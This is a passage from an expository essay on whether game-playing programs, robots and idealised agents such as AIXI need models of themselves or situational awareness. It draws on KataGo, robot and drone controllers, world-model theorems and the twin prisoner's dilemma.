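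KataGo does not make this inference. Its weights stay fixed while it plays, and it carries nothing over from earlier games. Memory alone would not be enough, because a record of past games would help only if the program used it to give its own forecasts less weight, and it would then have a model of its own reliability. Tseng and colleagues suggest a related remedy, in which the program updates itself during play while an attacker is trying to learn its weaknesses.

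Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, made this kind of adjustment in a three-game match against KataGo in July 2026. He began each game with two extra stones on the board, worth about 18 points, and lost the first. According to Morse, KataGo opened with a strange move, and Shin took this as a sign that it would try to exploit him. He played too defensively, then too aggressively. This belief seems to have made him play worse.

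Shin changed his plan for the second game. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, he chose a long, standard opening sequence that fills much of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points. In the third game he again avoided large fights and won by 11.5. He had recognised that he was likely to go wrong in complicated fights against KataGo, so he steered the games away from them. He won both games without finding a flaw like the ring.

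KataGo also opened the third game differently from the first two (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). Its weights were fixed and it had no record of the earlier games, so it could not have changed its opening in response to losing, although its operators could have changed a setting.

The match is only loosely comparable to the attacks. Besides the extra stones, Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Morse believes the organisers also turned down some of the settings that make KataGo play aggressively when it gives a handicap.

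Morse's account of the second game involves a different kind of missing information. Shin had studied KataGo's own analysis and memorised the correct replies in the long opening sequence. Nothing in KataGo's input indicated that its opponent was human or might have prepared this way, and Morse thinks KataGo therefore overestimated how hard the sequence would be for Shin. This is one teacher's interpretation of one game, but if Morse is right, KataGo would have benefited from a small piece of situational awareness, namely that people can download it and learn its answers before they play it.

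Whether KataGo counts as superhuman depends on how its opponents are chosen. If P(σ) is the probability of meeting an opponent who plays strategy σ, its average result is

Σ P(σ) *u*(π, σ),

where *u*(π, σ) is now KataGo's own result. Opponents who build rings on purpose are so rare in ordinary play that they barely affect this sum, so KataGo can be far better than any human on average and still lose almost every game to one of them. The average stops being a useful guide once an opponent can study the program and choose σ to suit, as rivals in a market have good reason to do.

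## What robot and vehicle controllers know about their own bodies

A Go program has no body, so its results cannot show whether a system needs a model of its own body. Robots are better evidence, and several now beat skilled people at physical tasks. For example, Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, beat strong human players in 2025 and professionals in 2026.

### Ace

Ace is an arm with eight joints that holds a racket. Nine ordinary cameras track the ball 200 times a second, and three event-based sensors, which register only changes in brightness, measure its spin, according to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports a total delay between sensing and acting of 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels about 40 centimetres during Ace's delay and 4.6 metres, more than the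 length of the table, during a human player's. Human players therefore have to predict much of a fast shot, while Ace can still correct its swing.

Ace's policy learned its strokes entirely in simulation. During training, a separate network, the *critic*, served as the value function. It received perfect information about the simulated game, while the policy received only readings like those from real sensors. With the critic's feedback, the policy learned to combine these readings and anticipate the ball's path.

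According to heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*, Ace won three of five matches in April 2025 against elite players, meaning people with over ten years' experience who train about 20 hours a week. It lost both its matches against professionals but won one game, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*.

Sony AI then gave Ace larger networks, stronger motors and practice on shots recorded from better players. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played eight professionals between February and April 2026 and beat seven of them at least once. It beat three of the seven only in internal sessions without external umpires. With umpires present, Ace won all its matches against Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world in women's singles, and Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals.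 It won half its matches against one ranked man and a third of those against another.

Ace is not yet better than the best humans. Hirano guessed that it could reach the top ten among women but only around 50th place among men. All eight professionals were playing it for the first time, so nobody knows how it would do against a player who had studied it as closely as researchers studied KataGo. Its lack of emotion seems to have helped. Hirano usually looks for signs that an opponent is discouraged or flustered, but she found none in Ace, which "just resets" after a mistake.

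Ace's policy receives estimates of the ball's position and spin, and an instruction to use one of nine skills, each a combination of direction and spin type. Sony AI's accounts do not list any joint readings, but a policy that adjusts a swing up to 1,000 times a second presumably needs data on the arm's position. The policy also learned something about the arm's reach in training. For the 2026 matches, Sony AI added a reward that depended on the arm's dexterity at the moment of contact, to encourage the policy to reach a good hitting position early. A policy can earn this reward reliably only if its choices reflect the arm's geometry. But that information is stored in fixed weights, which would not change if a joint bent or a motor weakened.

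### Racing cars and drones

GT Sophy, an earlier program from Sony AI, reached superhuman control in the racing game Gran Turismo in 2022. It raced only in the game, so it never had to control a real car that behaved differently from the simulated one. Drones have this problem because their training simulators only approximate the forces on a real drone at high speed.

In 2022 a drone system called Swift became the first to beat champion-level human pilots in head-to-head races, a result published in *Nature* in 2023. Swift used a stereo camera on an indoor track. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs only one camera and a motion sensor. In April 2025 it won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against three human world champions. The organisers recorded no finishing times for its human opponents in those heats, or for the drone in the final, but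 the drone's times in the earlier rounds, 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, were well ahead of the next-best time in the tournament, 19.14.

MonoRace's policy is a small network with three layers of 64 units. Its 24 inputs include the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, and the position of the next gate. The researchers trained it on simulated drones whose thrust, drag and other properties varied at random, by 15 to 50 per cent for the fastest version. The drone finished that version's best lap even though the real forces sometimes differed from the standard model by more than 30 per cent.

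The random variation in training produced a policy that can fly many different drone bodies. The policy has no memory, so it cannot identify what kind of drone it is flying by comparing an earlier command with the result.

The software around the policy does contain an explicit model of the drone. In sharp turns, the acceleration exceeds what the motion sensor can measure, and the readings become very inaccurate. MonoRace therefore calculates the expected acceleration from the drone's physics and uses this figure whenever the sensor reading differs from it by more than 22 metres per second squared. In tests with one of the competition networks, two of four flights crashed without this correction, while all three flights with it succeeded. There were few flights, but the cause of the crashes was clear from the flight data.

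MonoRace also has a narrow model of its own reliability. The program that estimates the drone's position also tracks how uncertain that estimate is. When the motion sensor fails, the program raises the uncertainty and gives more weight to the camera. However, the policy does not receive the uncertainty figure, so it acts as if every position estimate were exact. Bahnam and colleagues list this as a weakness. AlphaZero's network produces no uncertainty figure for its judgement of a board position.

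The latest drones race against several opponents at once. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested their control policy against Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss champion. When each flew alone, the policy's best time for three laps was 16.07 seconds and Schaepper's was 17.11. In five one-against-one races, the policy always finished, while Schaepper completed 53 per cent of the distance on average because he took more risks when he was behind. The policy had one advantage, since motion-capture equipment measured every competitor's position and Schaepper saw only the video from his drone.

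This policy receives the drone's own position, velocity and orientation, the corners of the next two gates, and the relative position and velocity of each rival. Its input does not distinguish a human rival from another drone. Unlike MonoRace's policy, this one has a memory, which Geles and colleagues describe as a way to keep track of opponents' intentions. The memory could also hold information about the drone's own condition.

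### How a walking robot works out its own load

A robot that records its recent commands and movements can learn about its body by comparing them. Kumar, Fu and colleagues based the method *rapid motor adaptation* on this idea in *RMA* (2021). Their robot, the A1, weighs about 12 kilograms, has four legs and 12 motors, and walks without a camera.

The policy chooses a target angle for each joint, and a simple formula converts this into a torque, or turning force, for the motor:

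torque = 55 × (target angle − actual angle) − 0.8 × joint speed.

Suppose the robot is standing still and one knee needs a torque of 11 newton-metres to support its share of the weight. The formula produces this torque when the joint falls short of its target by 11 / 55 = 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. If extra cargo doubles the torque required, the shortfall grows to 0.4 radians. The shortfall therefore contains information about the load, but it is ambiguous because a weak motor also increases it. If the motor delivers only 90 per cent of the torque it should, the shortfall under the original load grows to 11 / (0.9 × 55) ≈ 0.22 radians.

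Kumar and colleagues trained the controller in simulation in two stages:

1. They varied 17 quantities at random, which together form a list *e*. A network μ compresses the list into eight numbers, *z* = μ(*e*). The policy π then chooses an action from the robot's current state *x*, its previous action and these numbers: *a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ). Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together, so *z* comes to hold whatever information helps the robot walk.
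2. A real robot has no access to *e*. The researchers therefore trained an *adaptation module*, φ, to estimate *z* from the last half-second of states and actions. Training reduces the squared error ‖*ẑ* − *z*‖², where *ẑ* is the estimate. The simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, including the poor early ones, so the module also learns from stumbles.

Fifteen of the 17 quantities describe the robot or its load. Three give the mass and position of the load, and 12 give the strength of the motors. The other two are the friction and height of the ground. On the real robot, with no further training, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second.

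Kumar and colleagues compared several controllers in simulation, under conditions slightly more varied than those in training:

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true *z* | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation, which estimates *z* | 73.5% |
| Policy trained without *z* to cope with all the variation | 62.4% |
| Policy that uses direct estimates of the 17 quantities | 56.5% |
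| Rapid motor adaptation with the module switched off | 52.1% |

Switching off the module lowers performance by 21 percentage points, but this overstates the value of a body model because the remaining policy had learned to rely on *z*. The full system beats a policy trained without *z* by 11 points, which is a fairer measure of the benefit. Like MonoRace, the policy trained without *z* handles variation by moving in a way that is safe for many bodies, and Kumar and colleagues found it too cautious.

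Estimating the 17 quantities directly worked less well than estimating *z*, probably because many of those quantities are hard to tell apart. The controller does not always need to distinguish them. If a knee sags while the robot is standing, a heavy load and a weak motor need much the same correction, so *z* can represent both the same way.

The real A1 carried up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, although it had trained with loads of at most six. With the module switched off and more than eight kilograms on its back, it usually stayed upright but did not move forward. Each test used about five trials.

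The estimate *ẑ* is a model of the robot's body by the definition used here, because it changes when the load or motor strength changes, and the policy acts on it. Unlike KataGo, which cannot check the label that describes its search budget, the A1 derives its estimate from its own movements. However, motor strength varied by only 10 per cent in training, so the experiments do not show that the robot could detect a broken leg. The eight numbers in *ẑ* also mix facts about the robot with facts about the ground, and nothing marks which part concerns the robot. When the A1 walked onto oily plastic, two of the numbers changed as it began to slip and stayed changed while the surface remained slippery.

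### Robots that model their bodies explicitly

Other engineers give a robot a separate model of its own structure, which it can use for many tasks. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson popularized this approach with *Resilient machines through continuous self-modeling* (2006). Their four-legged robot inferred its own structure from how its sensors responded when it moved. After it lost part of a leg, it revised the model and used it to find a new way of walking. *Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026) contrasts such robots with ones that recover by trial and error, for example by testing gaits from a prepared collection.

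Later robots build richer models from cameras. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), Hu, Lin and Lipson filmed an arm with four joints as it moved at random. From the video, a network learned to predict which points in space the arm would occupy for any set of joint angles. The arm could then plan a path around an obstacle without anyone supplying equations for its geometry. When they replaced one link with a bent one, the camera images no longer matched the predictions. Retraining on new images reduced the error, but they measured recovery by prediction accuracy, not by how well the arm did its tasks.

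A legged robot can sometimes identify damage without a camera. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), the robot records lost or faulty limbs as a list of ones and zeros. It keeps walking with its normal gait while an algorithm uses motion-sensor readings and simulations of possible injuries to work out which limbs are affected. The designers avoided random test movements, which could have damaged the robot further.

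The clearest measurements of recovery come from a soft robotic wrist. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, cut its flexible actuators with scissors, melted them and glued them back together. The wrist needs to estimate the forces on it from how far its actuators have moved, and damage makes these estimates wrong. Before the tests, the researchers had trained one network to compress 54 possible cuts and burns into three numbers, *z*, and another, *W*, to predict forces from *z* and the actuator's position *P*. After new damage, the system blends predictions for a range of imaginary damaged wrists,

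predicted force = Σ αₖ *W*(*P*, *z*ₖ),

and chooses the weights αₖ that best fit a few seconds of fresh data. This cut the error in its force predictions by 90 per cent. On a task that involved tracing a contour by feel, the wrist recovered up to all of its original performance, so full recovery was the best case and not the rule. It also needed a force sensor or an object of known weight to supply correct values for the fit.

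A robot can recover from damage without a body model. Avtges and colleagues acknowledge that methods which adapt behaviour directly can do very well on a clearly defined task. A body model, however, can also be used by other programs for sensing, planning and navigation. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a simulated two-legged walker has a world model but no separate description of its body. The researchers weakened one of its joints by halving the gear ratio. The system detected the change when its predictions failed and began to retrain, which KataGo does not do during a match. Within about two minutes of simulated time, the walker was approaching its earlier performance.

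A robot in a shared space must also be able to tell which of the bodies it sees is its own. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, taught this to a humanoid with 29 joints without labelling its body in the training images. An outside camera filmed it beside a person or, in simulation, beside an identical robot. The robot's joint readings should match one of the bodies in an image taken at the same moment, but probably none in an image from another time. After training on this difference, the system picked out the right body in more than 99.5 per cent of test images.

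The robot then learned a three-dimensional model of itself from the images of the body it had picked out. With this model it touched a lamp in 44 of 50 attempts and reached one through a hole in a board in 10 of 14. The model's quality depended on whether the robot had identified its own body correctly. When Chen and colleagues deliberately swapped the two bodies in a tenth of the training images, "ghost" parts began to appear around the other body, and when they did so in half of the images, the model became almost useless.

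This is a physical counterpart to the self-locating knowledge that Berglund and colleagues require for situational awareness. The robot has a description of a humanoid and connects it to the body it controls. It still has no information about who built it or why.

### Why controllers model bodies but not overseers

The networks whose inputs the researchers list in full receive a good deal of information about their bodies:

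| Policy | About its own body | About its surroundings | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoRace | Position, velocity, orientation, rotation | Next gate | None |
| Geles and colleagues' drone | Position, velocity, orientation | Next two gates; rivals' positions and velocities | Yes |
| A1 with rapid motor adaptation | Joint angles and speeds, tilt, foot contacts, last action; estimated load and motor strength | Estimated friction and ground height | Last half-second |

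Step 2 of the argument from Part 1, that these systems have no model of themselves, is therefore false for many robots if a model of the body counts. It remains very plausible if the step is only about situational awareness, because no input in the table describes the training procedure, the organisation that runs the robot or the person who can switch it off.

The difference has the same explanation as KataGo's use of its search budget. A robot's load varies in training and affects both the reward and the input, while who manufactured the robot doesn't affect how it should place its feet. These cases show that a controller can do without information that is irrelevant to its task, but they aren't evidence that it could do without such information if the task depended on it.

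Most of the updating also happens outside the robot. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers typically train a humanoid's policy, freeze it and then deploy it for months or years while the robot's parts wear and its sensors drift. MonoRace's camera shifted whenever the drone crashed, so the team flew it again with a safer network, used the recorded images to recalculate the camera's angle, and corrected the drone's model.

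### Robots that run on language models

The newest robot controllers are less useful as examples of competence without situational awareness. Many now use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements and are usually built on language models. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family is one example. Nguyen and colleagues describe how language models can also plan a humanoid's longer tasks and divide them into steps.

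Leading language models can recognise themselves as AI, so their success at controlling a robot, like the success of the models that play Diplomacy, cannot show that the task is possible without situational awareness. But they may not use this ability when picking up a cup, so their success does not show that the task requires situational awareness either. To find out, researchers would have to remove or alter the model's knowledge that it is an AI and measure whether the robot's performance changed.

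Some of these models seem to know more about being an AI than about having a body. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the humanoid's joint angles and an image of two bodies, and asked which body matched, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.5 was right for 43 per cent of the images with a person and 62 per cent of those with another robot, while Gemini was right for 63 and 59 per cent. Neither model had been trained on this robot, whereas Chen and colleagues' own network had, so a language model adapted to the robot might do much better.

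## What the theory says about when an agent must model itself

The A1 robot estimates its load because the load varies and affects how it should walk. Examples like this show only what particular systems use. A few mathematical results and some long-running arguments in decision theory address the more general question of what any system would need for a given task.

### Playing from outside and acting from within

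Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduce the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and which action she takes is one more fact about that world. Their situations differ in four ways:

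- Alexei has fixed channels for input and output. Emmy has no such clean boundary, and if the world contains a copy of her, the same decision may occur in two places.
- Alexei can hold every game he might be playing in his head. Emmy is smaller than her world and cannot store even one complete description of it.
- Alexei never needs to think about himself. Emmy can reason about herself and change how she thinks, for better or worse.
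- Nothing in the game can alter Alexei. Emmy consists of the same kinds of parts as the things around her, so whatever breaks them can break her.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Meulemans and colleagues call them *decoupled*, because each agent's theory of the world does not include the agent itself, and call agents like Emmy *embedded*.

AlphaZero resembles Alexei because its search feeds a move into the rules and gets back a position, and no move can change the search program. But Alexei knows how any game would respond to any input, while AlphaZero has the rules but cannot work out all their consequences. The computer that runs AlphaZero is part of the world, as Emmy is, and can overheat or lose power. The program can leave the computer out of its model because nothing on the board depends on it. The A1 falls between Alexei and Emmy, since it estimates properties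 of its load and motors but not of the computer that does the estimating.

### AIXI and the anvil

The most precise description of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learner. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its world. A program *q* fits the evidence if, given the actions AIXI has taken, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards AIXI has received. Each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so simpler worlds count for more.

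Suppose that only two programs fit, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so AIXI considers the first eight times as likely and gives it a probability of 8/9. If pulling a lever earns a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, while leaving it alone earns 0.5 in both, then pulling it has an expected reward of 0.89, and AIXI pulls it. The full formula does this for all programs at once and looks ahead from the current step *k* to a final step *m*:

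*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)).

The maximisations are over AIXI's actions, the outer sums are over the observations and rewards that might follow, and the last sum is over the programs that would produce them.

The formula supplies AIXI's actions to each program from outside, up to step *m*, and assumes that every later action will be the best one available. So no hypothesis allows for an event that changes how AIXI calculates. AIXI also could not appear in one of its own hypotheses, because each hypothesis is a computer program and, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, no computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation.

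The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Anvil Problem*, predicted that a robot whose computer somehow ran AIXI would sooner or later drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. A sensor pointed at its memory cells would not help. According to the online dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXI could learn to predict the sensor's readings and still be confident that damage to its body would never corrupt its memories.

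Punishing AIXI after the anvil has landed is too late. In the dialogue's account, Hutter suggests having a person watch AIXI and lower its reward as soon as it starts to lift the anvil. This would probably work for anvils, but AIXI would learn only that lifting them is unrewarding, not that it can be damaged. The person would therefore have to foresee every other danger too.

Hutter also doubted that the problem would matter in practice. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed it with him reported his view that an agent would form a self-model by watching itself act through its own camera. The commenter added that AIXI can represent a future in which its observations stop, because some programs run forever without producing further output. AIXI could therefore learn that robots stop working when anvils hit them, and perhaps that its own observations would end if an anvil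 hit it. But it could not represent a blow that leaves it running and changes how it calculates. The anvil is a slightly unfair example, because any agent that learns by trial and error, with or without a self-model, has trouble with mistakes it can make only once.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved formal versions of several of these complaints. They mainly studied a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. This variant also fails, even though self-prediction seems like the obvious remedy. Meulemans and colleagues explain that its behaviour is too complex to be among the hypotheses it considers, and that it never learns to predict some sequences of actions and observations. An agent that predicts itself also needs a hypothesis that describes it correctly.

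### Competence at many goals requires a world model

AIXI, by definition, has no model of itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked in *General agents contain world models* what any competent agent must have learned, whatever its design.

The agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. *P* is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. An agent with δ = 0.5 must achieve every goal at least half as often as the best agent would. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, this agent must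 achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues proved that for any such agent with *n* greater than 1, an observer can work out an estimate *P̂* of each probability just from how the agent acts when given different goals. The error satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *P* = 0.5 and *n* = 101, the limit is √(0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07 for a perfect agent (δ = 0) and √(0.5 / 50) = 0.10 for an agent with δ = 0.5. An agent can therefore be half as successful as the best possible one and still reveal the probability to within 0.10. If it keeps δ = 0.5 on goals with up to 10,001 subgoals, the limit falls to 0.01.

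The proof works by giving the agent a series of bets. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it seven times out of ten. The agent has to push the door ten times, closing it whenever it opens, and can choose between two goals: the door opens at most *r* times, or more than *r* times. Each goal requires a different first action, so an observer can see which one the agent has chosen. When *r* is 6, "more than six" has a 65 per cent chance and a perfect agent chooses it. When *r* is 7, "at most seven" has a 62 per cent chance and the agent switches. An observer who sees the agent switch at 7 can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

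This method needs no access to the agent's activations, unlike the probes that researchers used on chess and Sokoban networks. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents they had trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

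The theorem guarantees little about rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the error limit for a perfect agent with *n* = 101 is about 0.014, which is larger than *P*. Such an agent might not have learned that the event can happen.

An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need a world model. To have the best chance of opening the door with one push, it needs to know which way of pushing works best, but not how often that works. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover any useful estimate of *P* from the behaviour of such an agent, even a perfect one.

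Their main proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the world and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because otherwise an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would count as competent, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as *n* grows, roughly in proportion to log *n* / *n*.

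The extended result holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because, in the bets the proof uses, an agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random, so it needs to know only which outcome is more likely. It can even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about what the agent observes instead of the real state, a perfect agent might not need to know *P*. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

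### What the theorem does not cover

Neither paper applies the theorem to programs like AlphaZero or to self-models, so the conclusions in this part are inferences from its assumptions.

The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many different goals in the same world. A chess agent of that kind would have to be good at winning, but also at goals such as losing exactly three pawns or getting its king to a particular corner. AlphaZero's only goal is to win, so the theorem does not imply that it has a world model. It has one because its designers supplied the rules. He and colleagues found errors in MuZero's model for rarely chosen actions, which is unsurprising because an agent with a single goal can do well without knowing much about the consequences of moves it would never play.

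The theorem also does not prove that a competent agent needs a self-model. The probabilities it recovers describe how the world's states respond to actions, and the agent that chooses the actions is not one of those states. If the states included the condition of a robot's motors, a robot that was competent at enough goals would encode some information about its body. But the theorem assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other. A world in which the agent can be permanently shut down violates this assumption, because the agent cannot reach any other state after the shutdown.

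The proof depends on the assumption that every state is reachable, because its bets require the agent to repeat the same action many times, and no agent can be permanently shut down a hundred times. The assumption allows for a shutdown followed by a restart, but not for irreparable damage. The theorem also doesn't cover retraining, because it describes an agent whose policy stays fixed. Cifuentes keeps the reachability assumption. These proofs do not show that a very capable agent must know a lot about how people could shut it down, though it may well.

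Richens and colleagues also caution that their result shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Meulemans and colleagues treat the agent as part of the world it predicts. An ordinary decoupled learner has hypotheses about its environment and revises them when it observes something. Their embedded agent has hypotheses about whole *universes*, which include both the agent and its surroundings. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and treats each action it takes as evidence about which universe it is in.

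That evidence is useful when other agents resemble it. Two AI systems might share a base model or have arrived separately at similar solutions to similar problems. In either case, what one does is a clue to what the other will do.

The standard example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays once against a copy of itself. Both choose at the same time, and each wants only the highest payoff for itself. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent receives:

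| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. The expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

defect: 1*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*.

Cooperating is better when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, or when *p* is greater than 5/7 (about 71 per cent). If the agent is 80 per cent sure of a match, it expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. If it is certain, it expects 3 and 1.

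A decoupled agent does not make this calculation, because in its hypotheses the twin's choice does not depend on the agent's own. If it thinks the twin will cooperate with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, whatever *q* is. Two decoupled twins therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. In zero-sum games like chess and two-player poker, the players cannot both gain by cooperating.

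Real agents would rarely have proof that they face a copy. Meulemans and colleagues therefore consider two identical agents that play repeatedly and each begin with a probability α that the other is a copy. They care only about the current round, so neither cooperates out of fear of retaliation. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agents cooperate once

α > *m* / (1 + *m*),

where *m* is the probability, according to the agent's initial beliefs, that an arbitrary player would have defected in every round so far. Suppose that α is 0.25 and that *m* starts at 1, then falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25 over the first three rounds. The threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.38, 0.29 and 0.20. The agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on, because an unrelated player would probably have done something different by then. But if *m* never falls below 0.1, agents that start with α below about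 0.09 defect forever. They are exact copies and they predict their own actions, but they never come to believe strongly enough that they are alike.

### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists reject this argument for cooperating. The twins choose separately, so neither choice affects the other. Defecting earns the agent more in both cases, 5 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects. Cooperating may be a sign that the twin is cooperating too, but it doesn't cause the twin to cooperate, so the agent would give up money and gain only evidence about the twin's choice.

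Meulemans and colleagues follow *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action an agent would most like to learn it had taken. Its defenders reply that twins who reason this way get 3 each, while twins who reason causally get 1 each. A causal theorist can answer that each twin in the second pair was unlucky to face an opponent that was going to defect, since cooperating would then have earned 0. Demski and Garrabrant connect the disagreement to where an agent draws the boundary around itself, because it might regard itself as controlling only its own action or both twins' actions.

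The dispute matters here because a self-model does not lead to cooperation unless the agent also has a suitable decision rule. A causal version of the embedded agent could have the same hypotheses about universes and make the same predictions of its own behaviour. But while planning, it would update its beliefs only on observations, not on the actions it was considering, so it would defect.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential rule. It fits current machine-learning models, which estimate what tends to accompany an action rather than what the action causes, and it opens up new ways to cooperate. The second reason makes the rule attractive but does not show that it is the right theory of rational choice.

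Their results also concern idealised agents. The guarantees hold only if the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent itself in it. This is hard to arrange when two agents model each other, because enlarging one agent's set of hypotheses can change its behaviour in ways the other agent's set doesn't cover. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists, but no real computer could run it exactly.

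### How self-knowledge can get in the way

Predicting one's own actions can also make it harder to choose between them. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. Suppose the agent already knows that it will take the $5. To work out what it would get by taking the $10, it might calculate

P(outcome | take $10) = P(outcome and take $10) / P(take $10) = 0 / 0,

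which has no value. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring their agents to give every possible action at least a small probability.

Agents that reason by logical proof face a stranger problem. Consider one that looks for proofs about what each choice would earn. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 earns more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let *S* be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The agent ends up proving *S* as follows:

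1. Suppose that a proof of *S* exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of *S* is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
4. So a proof of *S* would make *S* true. According to Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic, any statement for which one can prove this is itself provable.
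5. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly by making the $10 the default, but more thinking would still not correct the mistake, because the agent's own behaviour makes the bad reasoning valid. AlphaZero cannot make this mistake, because its search treats each move as a free input to the rules of the game.

### When a self-model is idle, useful or necessary

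A fact about an agent, such as who owns a Go program, is idle if it never changes what the agent's actions would lead to. A plan that was best before the agent learned such a fact is still best afterward. Facts about the agent can stop being idle when the world contains copies of it, people who react to what it is, or events that can alter it.

An agent can also predict its own behaviour without the prediction affecting what it does. Meulemans and colleagues' ideal embedded agent plans arbitrarily far ahead, and as it plans, it replaces its prediction of what it will do with the best thing it could do. They prove that if this agent also believes its policy carries no information about anything else in the universe, it acts exactly like a decoupled agent.

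Self-prediction becomes useful when the agent cannot plan to the end. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, looks one step ahead and assumes that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. The self-model learns from each improved choice, so the next choice builds on better predictions. Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI, which plans everything out. AlphaZero and MuZero use their priors and value functions in much the same way. In all three systems, a model of the agent's own behaviour makes up for limited planning, and the agent can still be decoupled. Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions.

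A self-model is necessary under the stricter condition that one policy must choose the best action for agents whose differences change what that action is. This follows from the definition of a policy. Suppose a robot can fetch a tool by going through a room at 70 degrees or by taking a longer route around it. The computer fails at 60 degrees in half of these robots and at 90 in the other half, so the first half should take the longer route and the second should go through the room. A policy with no information about which computer the robot has must treat both kinds alike, so it cannot choose the best route for both. To do that, it must receive or work out a fact about its own hardware and act on it, which makes that fact part of a self-model.

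The argument applies only when the fact about the agent varies. If every computer failed at 60 degrees, training could produce a policy that always avoided hot rooms, and no part of that policy would have to track the limit. Ace's policy handles the reach of its arm this way.

The same condition applies to situational awareness. A system needs to know who oversees it, or whether it is still in training, if the answer varies between situations, changes which action is best, and isn't always accompanied by another clue that would work just as well. Go never meets this condition. Diplomacy came close, since some players tried to identify the AI so they could attack it.

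## What happened when game-playing methods were put to practical work

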